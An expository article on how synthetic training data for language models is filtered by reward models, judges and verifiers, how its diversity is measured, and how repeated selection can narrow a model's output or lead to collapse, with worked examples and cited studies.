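# Quality filtering and diversity in synthetic training data for language models

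## How synthetic data is generated and filtered, and how its diversity is measured

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model rather than a person. Developers usually generate more than they need: they sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and train only on the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, ranks this procedure among the most widely used and least documented in the field. Synthetic datasets have grown quickly. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers from 2023, held 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (the words and word-pieces that models process). OpenThoughts 3, a set of worked reasoning from 2025, has roughly 10 billion tokens by Lambert's estimate.

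Filtering is meant to improve the quality of individual texts, but its effect on the diversity of the whole set depends on how the texts are scored. A scorer that favours text to which a model assigns high probability will discard good but unusual answers along with bad ones. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, concluded from the literature of the time that the quality of training data mostly helps a model on tests that resemble the data, while diversity helps on tests that do not. If they are right, a filter that reduces diversity can raise scores on tests that resemble the training data while causing harm that shows up only on tests that differ from it.

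### From a prompt to a training example

Lambert asked two chat models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. This request has no single correct answer, so a developer who wants training data from it has to choose among answers by some standard of quality.

The prompt most often comes from the instructions used in an earlier stage of training, though a language model can also write new prompts from a few seed examples. The generator, the model that writes the candidate texts, then produces a batch of poems. The poems differ because the generator draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common temperatures and says successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more candidates. A scorer gives each poem a number, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring poem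 or the top few. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the prompt and the kept poems, with the same training objective as for human-written examples. This training raises the probability of the kept poems token by token and doesn't use the rejected ones.

This is rejection sampling: generating several candidates and training only on those that pass a score or a check. The name comes from statistics, where one draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepts only the draws that fit a harder one. When the developer keeps the single highest-scoring candidate out of n for each prompt, the procedure is best-of-n. (Lambert reserves that term for picking an answer at the moment of use, with no training afterwards; other authors apply it to training data as well.)

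In a well-known early case, described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the latest version of its chat model, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned on it and repeated the cycle. Meta did this only with the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a similar loop that generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts per round and keeps 2,048 of the 65,536 candidates. The selection ratio, the share of candidates that the filter keeps, is therefore 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

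### The scorers

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. The commonest kind, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats under the name of Bradley–Terry reward model, turns two such numbers into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

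Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The number is therefore a prediction of preference, and it can reflect anything that swayed the people or models who made the comparisons, such as length or a familiar tone.

A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare texts. It receives the prompt, one or more candidates and written instructions. Depending on the instructions, it produces an output such as a grade from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers or a written criticism. Havrilla and colleagues describe a way to get a finer score from a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is coherent, by dividing the model's probability for "yes" by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". According to Lambert, models before the GPT-4 generation were too unreliable as judges to supervise a data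 pipeline.

For mathematics and code, a verifier can check a solution's correctness, though not its quality. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the program against unit tests, and returns pass or fail. In the rejection sampling that *B-STaR* (2024) uses as a baseline, the developer samples several solutions to each problem and trains on those with the right answer. Because the verifier doesn't check the reasoning, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still passes. Some learned scorers fall between verifiers and preference models. An outcome reward model learns from correct and incorrect solutions to estimate whether a new one is correct, and a process reward model scores every step.

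In the pipelines described so far, scorers rate each text without access to the data the developer has already kept. A tenth goldfish poem with the same rhymes and closing thought as the previous nine therefore gets the same score it would have got alone. A developer can average quality scores across individual texts, but diversity is a property of the whole set, and Havrilla and colleagues remark that it is hard to define for a single text.

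### Selection per prompt and from one pool

How the developer uses the scores matters as much as which scorer produced them. In a small example from Lambert, a developer chooses five training examples from 20 candidates, four for each of five prompts. The table shows the rewards and the results of choosing either the best candidate for each prompt or the five best overall.

| Prompt | Rewards of the four candidates | Kept per prompt | Kept from one pool |
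|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep a quarter of the candidates. Pooling raises the average reward from 0.76 to 0.78, but it drops prompt 5 from the training data and includes prompt 3 twice. If prompt 5 were the only prompt about contract law, the training data would no longer cover that subject.

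Pooled scores also call for caution because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt would therefore change nothing in training. Comparisons between goldfish poems don't determine whether a good one should outscore a good contract summary, but a pooled rule relies on that ranking. A fixed cut-off can also remove a prompt entirely if none of its candidates reach it, as can a verifier if every sampled solution to a hard problem fails.

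Selecting answers separately for each prompt preserves across-prompt diversity, the range of prompts, topics and tasks in the data set. It does not protect within-prompt diversity, the difference among answers to the same prompt, which best-of-n eliminates by keeping only one answer. If the scorer gives higher scores to a certain opening and layout, selection keeps the candidate closest to that style for each prompt, so the kept answers can also become more alike across prompts.

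Some pipelines combine the rules. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a web-search agent, first discards every attempt whose reward falls below a threshold, then keeps only the attempt with the most tool calls for each query. The stated reason for the second step is diversity. This step stops a query from appearing repeatedly in the data set, but it also leaves only one way of answering each query. The first step has already removed queries whose attempts all fell below the threshold.

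### Measures of diversity

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part definition of diversity from earlier work in ecology and economics. Variety is the number of categories in a collection, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. A filter can reduce any one of these without affecting the others, and the usual diversity measures differ in how strongly they respond to each.

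The oldest measure still in wide use counts words. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, divided the number of different words, and of different two-word sequences, by the total number of words that their model had generated. Later work generalises this to n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and divides by the number of n-grams. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) computes it over a whole set of texts:

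distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the set) / (number of all n-grams in the set)

Distinct-n, the number of different n-token sequences divided by the total number of such sequences, equals 1 when no sequence occurs twice. The ratio tends to fall as a collection grows, because common words recur and new ones become rarer. A filter that discards 31 of every 32 texts will therefore usually raise distinct-n, even if it picks at random. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) replaces the denominator with the expected number of different tokens in a text of the same length whose tokens are drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of C tokens, that expectation is V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C).

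Self-BLEU looks at overlap between texts. BLEU is a score from machine translation, between 0 and 1, for how many n-grams a text shares with one or more reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it inward by using the rest of the collection as the references:

Self-BLEU(S) = average over all texts s in S of BLEU(s, all other texts in S)

A higher Self-BLEU score means less diversity. The score depends heavily on the settings. Zhu and colleagues report 0.916 with the two-word version and 0.408 with the five-word version for the same model. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that no standard implementation seems to exist and that the original code may include each text among its own references, which would raise the scores. It is therefore best not to compare Self-BLEU scores from different papers.

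Measures based on embeddings aim at meaning. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, computed by a model that places similar texts near each other. With e₁ to e_N for the vectors of N texts, the simplest measure averages the distance over all pairs:

mean pairwise distance = average over all pairs i < j of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so identical texts add nothing to the average distance. The measure is intuitive and popular, but it levels off as the number of kinds of text grows, which is a weakness for large data sets. Suppose a collection consists of k equally common kinds, with distance 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds. Two texts drawn at random are then 1 − 1/k apart on average. A filter that eliminated 50 of 100 kinds would lower the average from 0.99 to 0.98, which most readers of a results table would take for no change.

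The effective number avoids this. It is the exponential of the entropy, where pᵢ is the share of the collection that belongs to kind i:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If ten answers are split evenly between two kinds, the entropy is ln 2 and the effective number is 2. If nine are of one kind and one is of the other, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325, and the effective number is about 1.38, meaning the collection is as diverse as one with 1.38 equally common kinds. If a collection of 100 equally common kinds loses half of them, the effective number falls from 100 to 50. For the prompts in Lambert's example, the effective number is 5 with selection per prompt and about 3.8 with selection across the pool, which leaves out one prompt and includes another twice.

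The drawback is that someone has to sort the texts into kinds first. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, removed that requirement by starting from similarities. For n texts one fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, using 1 for a text compared with itself, divides the table by n and computes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares:

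Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a score of v means the collection is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples. If the two kinds of answer above have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is again 1.38. If the kinds have a similarity of 0.5, even the five-to-five split scores only about 1.75. The calculation is slow for large collections because its running time grows with the cube of n, but when the similarities come from embeddings with d dimensions, an equivalent method takes time on the order of d² × n.

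Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity, including the Vendi score and mean pairwise distance. They built sequences of five data sets, each with 10,000 items, in which only variety, only balance or only disparity increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the five in the right order. No measure responded to only one of these components. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average rank correlation with the true order dropped to roughly half. The Vendi score reached 0.77 on those sentences, and Graph Entropy, which is computed on a network linking the embeddings, reached 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. Their own robustness check weakens that advice a little, because mean pairwise distance became a reasonable measure of variety and balance with a different embedding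 model. The advice may also apply less well to synthetic data sets, which often hold long answers, because the tests used single sentences.

Word-based and meaning-based measures can give opposite results. Li and colleagues noticed that one technique for varying their model's replies changed the wording but not the meaning, as in "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". Those replies share only the word "I" and no two-word sequence, so distinct-2 is a perfect 1, although an embedding that captures meaning should place them close together. Conversely, "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" overlap almost completely but give opposite advice. Embedding-based measures also depend on what the embedding represents. When Su and colleagues switched to a model that represents style, the measures could no longer detect differences of topic. General-purpose measures of either sort can also miss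 the order of operations in a mathematical solution or the technique used in a program, which may be the relevant differences in those fields. A claim that filtering did or did not reduce diversity is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### Filter loss, mode collapse and model collapse

A filter can make a data set narrow, but the generator may have been narrow already, and filtering can't add kinds of answer that the generator never wrote. Zhu and colleagues use the term mode collapse for generators that produce only one output or a small family of very similar ones. They were describing generative adversarial networks, an older kind of model that learns by competing against a detector of fake data, but the term is now also used for language models that return nearly the same answer however often they are sampled. The conversation models of Li and colleagues showed a related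 imbalance in replies that had not been filtered. "I don't know" was the most probable reply to a question about the speaker's name and also to one about age, although only 0.45 per cent of the sentences in the training data contained the phrase.

Filter loss is the diversity lost between the generated candidates and the filtered data. Suppose people would answer a question in two ways, equally often, for an effective number of 2. If a generator splits its ten answers nine to one, the effective number is already down to 1.38 before filtering. If a filter then keeps the five highest-scoring answers and all are of the common kind, the effective number falls to 1. The scorer's preferences don't explain all of that last drop, because keeping five answers at random would lose the rare one half the time and leave an effective number of about 1.32 on average. The fair comparison is therefore between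 the filtered set and a random selection of the same size. Lambert's companion code for the textbook includes this control, pairing every run on reward-selected answers with one on randomly selected answers. He uses it to test whether the reward model improves accuracy on school mathematics problems, but it would work equally well for diversity.

Model collapse takes several generations to appear. A developer trains a model on model-written text, samples new text from the result and trains again. With each round, rare facts and styles become rarer and small errors accumulate. Lambert regards this as mostly a danger of unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and lists strong quality filters, human data, several different generators and the removal of duplicates as safeguards. A filter removes errors that would otherwise accumulate, but if its scorer gives typical text higher scores,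 it also removes rare material that collapse already makes rarer. In a loop like that of *Llama 2*, where each round's selected answers train the next round's generator, losing rare material to the filter in one round makes the next generator's output less varied.

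## Theory: what selection does to a distribution, once and repeatedly

For a given prompt, the generator answers with text x with probability p(x). Filtering replaces p with the distribution of the kept answers, which the next model learns from. How much the two distributions differ depends on which answers score highly and how strictly the developer filters by score.

### One pass with a soft filter

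Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a filter modelled on people who ask an image generator for several pictures and keep their favourite. The generator draws K candidates, and the filter keeps one of them at random, with better odds for higher rewards:

P(keep xₖ) = exp(r(xₖ)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

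With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The filter is soft because a low-scoring candidate sometimes wins.

Consider one candidate that happens to be x. Its chance of winning is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of that term and the terms of its K − 1 rivals. Any of the K candidates could have been x, so the kept distribution is

kept(x) = p(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average over K − 1 random rivals of K·exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + sum of the rivals' exp(r)]

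The denominator always exceeds exp(r(x)), so the weight H(x) is always below K. For example, one pass with four candidates can't make any answer more than four times as common. The weight has no lower bound above zero, so an answer with a low enough reward can nearly disappear in one pass.

As K grows, the denominator divided by K approaches Z, the average of exp(r) over the generator's output. The weight then becomes exp(r(x))/Z:

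kept(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)) / Z

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that, for bounded rewards, the finite-K weight differs from this limit by at most a multiple of √(log K / K).

The answers may fall into types, such as rhymed and unrhymed poems. The filter multiplies each type's share by the average of exp(r) within that type, divided by Z. If the scores have the same distribution in every type, these averages all equal Z, so the mix of types stays the same apart from chance, even if the filter discards 31 answers out of 32.

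The filter can favour one type over another even when their average rewards are equal, because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores. Suppose two types have the same mean reward, but rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and identical in the second. The average of exp(r) is then about 1.65 times higher in the first type, so filtering increases its share relative to the second.

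The same arithmetic applies to prompts when a developer selects from one pool. Adding 1 to every reward for one prompt makes no difference in Bradley–Terry training, but it would multiply that prompt's share relative to any other prompt by about 2.7.

### A score that favours typical text

Suppose a scorer adds to each answer's quality a bonus for being probable:

r(x) = quality(x) + α·log p(x)

Because exp(α·log p(x)) equals p(x)^α, the distribution of kept answers is proportional to p(x)^(1+α)·exp(quality(x)). Among equally good answers, it is proportional to p(x)^(1+α), so any positive α shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/(1+α) has only approximately the same effect, because temperature acts on one token at a time rather than on whole answers.

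Suppose four equally good answers, each of a different type, have shares of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Their effective number is 2.81. With α = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration (researchers have estimated α for real scorers), each share is raised to the power 1.5, which gives 0.465, 0.125, 0.032 and 0.011. Dividing these by their sum gives new shares of about 0.73, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, and the effective number falls to 2.16. The rarest type loses almost two-thirds of its share in one pass, although its answers were as good as the others'. These figures are for a very large number of candidates. With only four, the first type's share rises to about 0.71 instead of 0.73.

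A rare answer can make up for the penalty with higher quality. To get the same score as an answer of the most common type, one of the rarest type needs a quality advantage of 0.5 × log(0.60/0.05), or about 1.24. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means a scorer judging quality alone would prefer the rarer answer 78 per cent of the time.

The example treats each type as a single text. But a type can be common because it has thousands of possible wordings, each improbable, while a rarer type has one stock phrasing. A scorer that rewards the probability of the exact text would then favour the rarer type. Typicality bias therefore narrows the range of types only if individual texts of the common types are also more probable than those of the rarer types.

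### Best-of-n

Best-of-n always selects the highest-scoring candidate, so chance plays no part once the candidates are drawn. Suppose v is the fraction of the generator's output that scores below a given candidate. For a random candidate, v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates has a v with density n·v^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1.

That density gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the kept distribution from the original. The divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied each answer's probability, averaged over the kept answers. It is 0 if selection changed nothing.

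KL = ∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1)·log(n·v^(n−1)) dv = log n − (n−1)/n

The integral is the sum of log n and n − 1 times the average of log v. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 2.50 for n = 32. The formula is exact when no two candidates tie. A language model can produce the same answer twice, however. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in that case. The true divergence is well below the bound when a single answer has a large probability, which is common with short answers.

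The bound limits how far selection can move the distribution but doesn't show the direction. A scorer that assigned each text a fixed random score would produce the same divergence as a reward model but leave the mix of types roughly unchanged. A small divergence therefore suggests that selection has preserved diversity, but judging the effect of a large one requires some knowledge of the scorer.

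In the four-type example, strict ranking by typicality favours the most common type much more strongly than soft selection does. Best-of-4 keeps the most common type unless all four candidates belong to other types, which happens with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent.

| Type | Generated | Kept, soft selection with α = 0.5 | Kept, best-of-4 ranked by typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.974 |
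| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.000006 |
| Effective number | 2.81 | 2.16 | 1.13 |

The divergence in the last column is 0.41, below the bound of 0.64. Any positive α would give the same column, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and typicality alone determines the order of equally good answers.

Real candidates differ in quality, which softens the effect. If quality varies randomly within each type, following a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with a standard deviation of about 1.28, best-of-K picks exactly as the soft filter does. The effect of best-of-K therefore depends on the size of the typicality bonus relative to the spread in quality. When candidates are nearly equal in quality, as they may be for a capable generator and an easy prompt, even a weak bias determines most choices.

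### How much of the variance lies in the tail

A filter that trims only the extremes of a continuous quantity, such as a coordinate of an embedding, removes a disproportionate share of its variance. If the quantity is normally distributed, dropping the 20 per cent of texts farthest from the mean leaves values within 1.28 standard deviations of it and removes 56 per cent of the variance. Keeping only the central half removes 86 per cent. A random filter of either size would leave the variance unchanged on average.

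The effect of soft selection on variance also depends on the shape of the score. A typicality bonus of α·log p divides the variance of a normal distribution by 1 + α, so α = 0.5 removes a third of it. A reward that is linear in the coordinate multiplies the normal density by exp(b·x), which moves the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. Selection for a trait that can increase without limit can therefore shift a distribution without narrowing it.

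### Repeated selection by the same reward

If the next model learns the kept distribution exactly, and the same reward then selects from that model's output, the effects multiply. After t rounds of soft selection from many candidates, the model's distribution is

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(t·r(x))

Small preferences compound quickly when selection is repeated. Suppose two kinds of answer start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.5, so the scorer picks the higher-reward kind 62 per cent of the time. After five rounds of selection, that kind makes up about 92 per cent of the output.

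The effect of a typicality bonus can grow even faster. After t rounds, the exponent 1 + α becomes 1 + αt if the bonus depends on the original generator's probabilities, or (1 + α)ᵗ if it depends on the current model's. With α = 0.5, the most common of the four types reaches 95 per cent after five rounds in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues note that t rounds of selection lead to the same distribution as this method with β = 1/t. Each extra round is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

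Their central result concerns the reward itself. With r* for the highest reward that the starting model can reach, the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · variance of exp(r) / exp(r*)

With many candidates, the new average of exp(r) is the old average of exp(2r) divided by the old average of exp(r). This equals the old average of exp(r) plus the old variance of exp(r) divided by that average. The average therefore keeps rising as long as rewards differ. Because the reward has a ceiling, the variance must shrink to zero. In the limit, the model produces only answers with the maximum reward, in the same relative proportions as the starting model.

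Repeated selection eliminates the variance of the reward, so its effect on diversity depends on how many answers tie for the highest score. A verifier that gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to the rest creates a large tie, so repeated selection removes wrong solutions without changing the relative proportions of the correct ones. A reward model with fine-grained scores produces few ties, so repeated selection eventually removes almost everything below the highest-scoring answers.

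The proof requires a bounded reward, which excludes the straight-line case above, and a starting model that already gives the best answers some probability. It also requires the same reward in every round and training on selected data alone, so it does not apply when developers update the reward model between rounds or mix in other data.

Ferbach and colleagues treat mixing separately. In each round, the training data consist of a reference distribution (real data, or output from the starting model) with weight 1/(1 + λ), and selected synthetic data with weight λ/(1 + λ). If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model's divergence from the reference never exceeds

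−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

This follows from the ceiling on H(x). Selection can multiply a probability by at most K, and the reference data dilute the increase before the next round. The condition requires selected synthetic data to make up less than 1/K of the training set. The limit is a quarter for four candidates, and between 10 and about 3 per cent for the 10 to 30 candidates that Lambert describes as typical. Data sets made mostly of selected model output far exceed these limits.

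A weaker guarantee holds for any K. If the model learns its training data exactly, no answer can fall below 1/(1 + λ) of its reference probability, because the reference data enter every round with that weight. For example, if a third of the data are synthetic, each answer keeps at least two-thirds of its reference probability.

The accompanying experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on 50,000 of them, then in each round generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When the reward used for selection was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the model's output collapsed to planes within ten rounds.

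A second reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class shares grew steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Of the paper's tests, this is the closest to typicality bias in text, where a score meant to measure quality also rises with the text's familiarity. When two-thirds of the training data were real, the shares stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off. That mixture meets the theorem's condition only for K = 2, so real data may stabilise training well beyond the range the proof covers.

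### Keeping all the earlier data

Adding real data in every round can be expensive. A cheaper precaution is to keep all the real and synthetic data from earlier rounds and add each new batch to it. Without selection, this works well in simple models. For example, an earlier result implies that when a normal distribution is re-estimated from all the accumulated data, with 200 new samples per round, its expected variance settles at about 99 per cent of the original value.

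In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that selection removes this protection. They had in mind a hospital or bank that checks synthetic records against its own limited data and keeps those that fit best. In their model, each round draws candidates from the current normal distribution, keeps a fixed share near a target point and adds those to the accumulated data. The mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero.

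The variance declines as a power law and is at most of order t^(−ψ) after t rounds. In one dimension, ψ is 1 minus the average squared distance of the kept samples from the current mean, measured in units of the current variance. The decline follows a power law because each new batch is a smaller share of the accumulated data. The batch at round t makes up about 1/t of the data and lowers the variance by a fraction of about ψ/t.

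In the earlier normal example, keeping the central 80 per cent in each round gives ψ = 0.56. If each batch replaces the last, the variance after ten rounds is 0.03 per cent of the original. If each batch is added to the earlier data instead, the variance is 29 per cent of the original after ten rounds and 8 per cent after a hundred. Accumulation slows the loss considerably, which may be enough for a developer who plans only a few rounds.

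This result is compatible with the bound of Ferbach and colleagues. They hold the proportion of reference data constant, whereas the proportion of original real data shrinks towards zero as synthetic data accumulate. Keeping the original data without adding more real data therefore doesn't stop the data set from drifting away from the real distribution.

The theorem applies to normal distributions and to a score with a single local peak, and the process must start and stay near that peak. But text has many separate modes, and a reward model may have many peaks. The assumption of a fixed, narrow target is more realistic, because developers use such a target when they rank candidates by similarity to a small trusted set.

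Image experiments by Qiao and colleagues only partly support the theory, because selecting towards a partial reference reduced coverage in some cases but not in others. The researchers split real photographs unevenly among ten parties, and the filters kept a quarter of the generated images in each of ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, three existing selection methods that used the skewed references covered less of the variety in real images than random selection did, with recall scores of 0.35 to 0.47 against 0.48. On photographs of faces, the same methods scored much higher than random selection, at 0.46 to 0.51 against 0.28. Selection with a reference built jointly from all ten parties' data beat random selection on all three image sets tested.

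### Alternating between rewards

All the results so far on repeated selection assume one reward or one target. Falahati and colleagues asked what happens if the filter uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise, choosing afresh for each selection. With many candidates, the update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)·[q·exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q)·exp(r₂(x))/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). Each reward has a region of near-optimal answers. Under the theorem's assumptions, all the probability moves into these two regions, and both survive. The first region's long-run share depends on how much each reward also favours the other region, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. If each reward scores the other's region 2 points lower than its own, leakage is e^(−2), or 0.14, and with q = 0.5 the first region ends up with between 42 and 58 per cent. As the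 gap widens, its share approaches q.

A case with two answers shows when a minority preference survives. Each of two rewards prefers its own answer by the same margin, and the minority's reward is used for a fraction q of selections. When the minority's answer is near extinction, it grows again only if the odds with which its reward prefers it exceed (1 − q)/q, which in Bradley–Terry terms means a preference probability above 1 − q. A reward used for 30 per cent of selections must therefore prefer its own answer with a probability above 70 per cent, and one used for 10 per cent must do so with a probability above 90 per cent.

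The proof assumes that the two regions don't overlap, that the starting model reaches both, and that no answer outside them gains probability. The last assumption excludes compromises, which are answers that score fairly high on both rewards but highest on neither. Such answers could gain probability in practice. In a simulation with two reward peaks, moving the peaks closer together made the distribution collapse onto a compromise between them.

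Many pipelines also combine several criteria by averaging them into one number. Unlike alternating between rewards, averaging produces a single reward, so under repeated selection the model converges to whatever scores highest on the average. Alternation does not correct a bias that both rewards share, however. If both score typical text higher, alternating between them preserves two clusters of answers but still reduces the variety within each.

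On CIFAR-10, with the same generator and selection procedure that Ferbach and colleagues had used, the benefit grew with the number of rewards. Each reward favoured one class. The entropies reported by Falahati and colleagues correspond to an effective number of 1.03 classes with one reward, 3.0 with two, 3.9 with three and 5.4 with five, out of ten classes. Unequal use of two rewards did worse than the theorem suggests. With q = 0.3 and little leakage, the model should settle near a 30–70 split, which has an entropy of 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.036, which is almost complete collapse. Finite samples or imperfect retraining could explain the difference. The result makes it doubtful that q can serve as a reliable control over the final mix, at least when one reward dominates. (A small test with GPT-2 varied only the preferred length of the text.)

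### When filtering improves a model

Filtering can also add information that the generator lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear regression, where a model estimates unknown coefficients from noisy data. The model first estimates the coefficients from a limited set of real data, then generates synthetic data. A verifier rejects points that are too far from its own estimate of the coefficients, and the model re-estimates them from what remains.

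After one round, part of the error comes from the finite number of synthetic samples and can be reduced by adding more. The rest depends on the verifier, which reduces the random error that the first estimate inherited from its small data set but pulls the estimate towards its own beliefs. Filtering therefore improves the model when the reduction in random error outweighs the verifier's bias. Over many rounds, with ever more synthetic samples per round, the estimate converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs, and a stricter verifier makes it converge faster to the same point.

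A simplified version shows how an early gain can turn into a loss. Each round moves the estimate halfway to the verifier's centre. The original squared error is 1, and the squared distance between the verifier's centre and the truth is 2. The expected squared error falls to 0.75 after the first round, rises to 1.19 after the second and approaches 2 with further rounds. A developer who tested only after the first round would conclude that filtering worked and might continue. If the squared distance between the verifier's centre and the truth were below 1, the long-run result would be better than the starting point.

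Yi and colleagues observed the early gains in an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. Their verifier, a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, had seen up to 60,000 real images. They kept the top 10 per cent of generated images for each digit over 40 rounds. This reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of the gap between generated and real images, to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued early or declined. They selected separately for each digit so that easily generated digits would not dominate the kept data and reduce its diversity. Even so, they attribute part of the final plateau to the verifier rejecting kinds of image that were harder to generate. Filtered training also improved a small language model's news summaries, where the filter compared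 each summary with a human reference.

The theorem assumes that the truth is a single set of coefficients, which limits what it can show about diversity. It measures the accuracy of those coefficients and has no term for the variety of the generated data. Describing a model as moving towards the truth is reasonable for a school mathematics problem with one right answer. But when a request has many good answers, the verifier's centre is only one preference among several, and convergence to it is the narrowing that Ferbach and colleagues describe.

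Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, claim that a suitably trained filter prevents collapse even with a constant number of samples per round. But their proof assumes that the random error added in each round shrinks to zero, which they justify by letting the number of samples grow. Their filter also learns from samples already labelled good or bad, so it depends on outside information, like the verifier in the digit experiment.

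### Exact learning and finite data

Ferbach et al. and Falahati et al. both assume that the next model reproduces the kept distribution exactly, which no real pipeline achieves. Fine-tuning on a few thousand answers changes a language model only partly, so a single round may narrow its output less than the formulas imply. Most developers also run only a handful of rounds, so the speed of narrowing is more relevant to them than its limit.

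The finite size of real data sets works in the opposite direction. A random set of 100 unfiltered answers from the four-type example has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing none of the rarest type. After soft selection with α = 0.5, the chance is 17 per cent, and after strict best-of-4 by typicality, the type is almost certain to be missing. In the idealised loops, a type whose probability reaches zero cannot return. A language model may still produce that type because it learned it from earlier training on human text, but the filtered data no longer contain any examples.

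## Do reward models and judges prefer typical text?

The calculations above assumed a scorer that gives probable text a bonus of α·log p. Researchers have looked for this bias in the human ratings used to train reward models and in the judgments of language models used as judges.

### Human ratings

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated α from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. They measured typicality by ℓ, the answer's average log-probability per token under a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with α·ℓ in place of the reward.

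The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59 per cent chance of getting the higher rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

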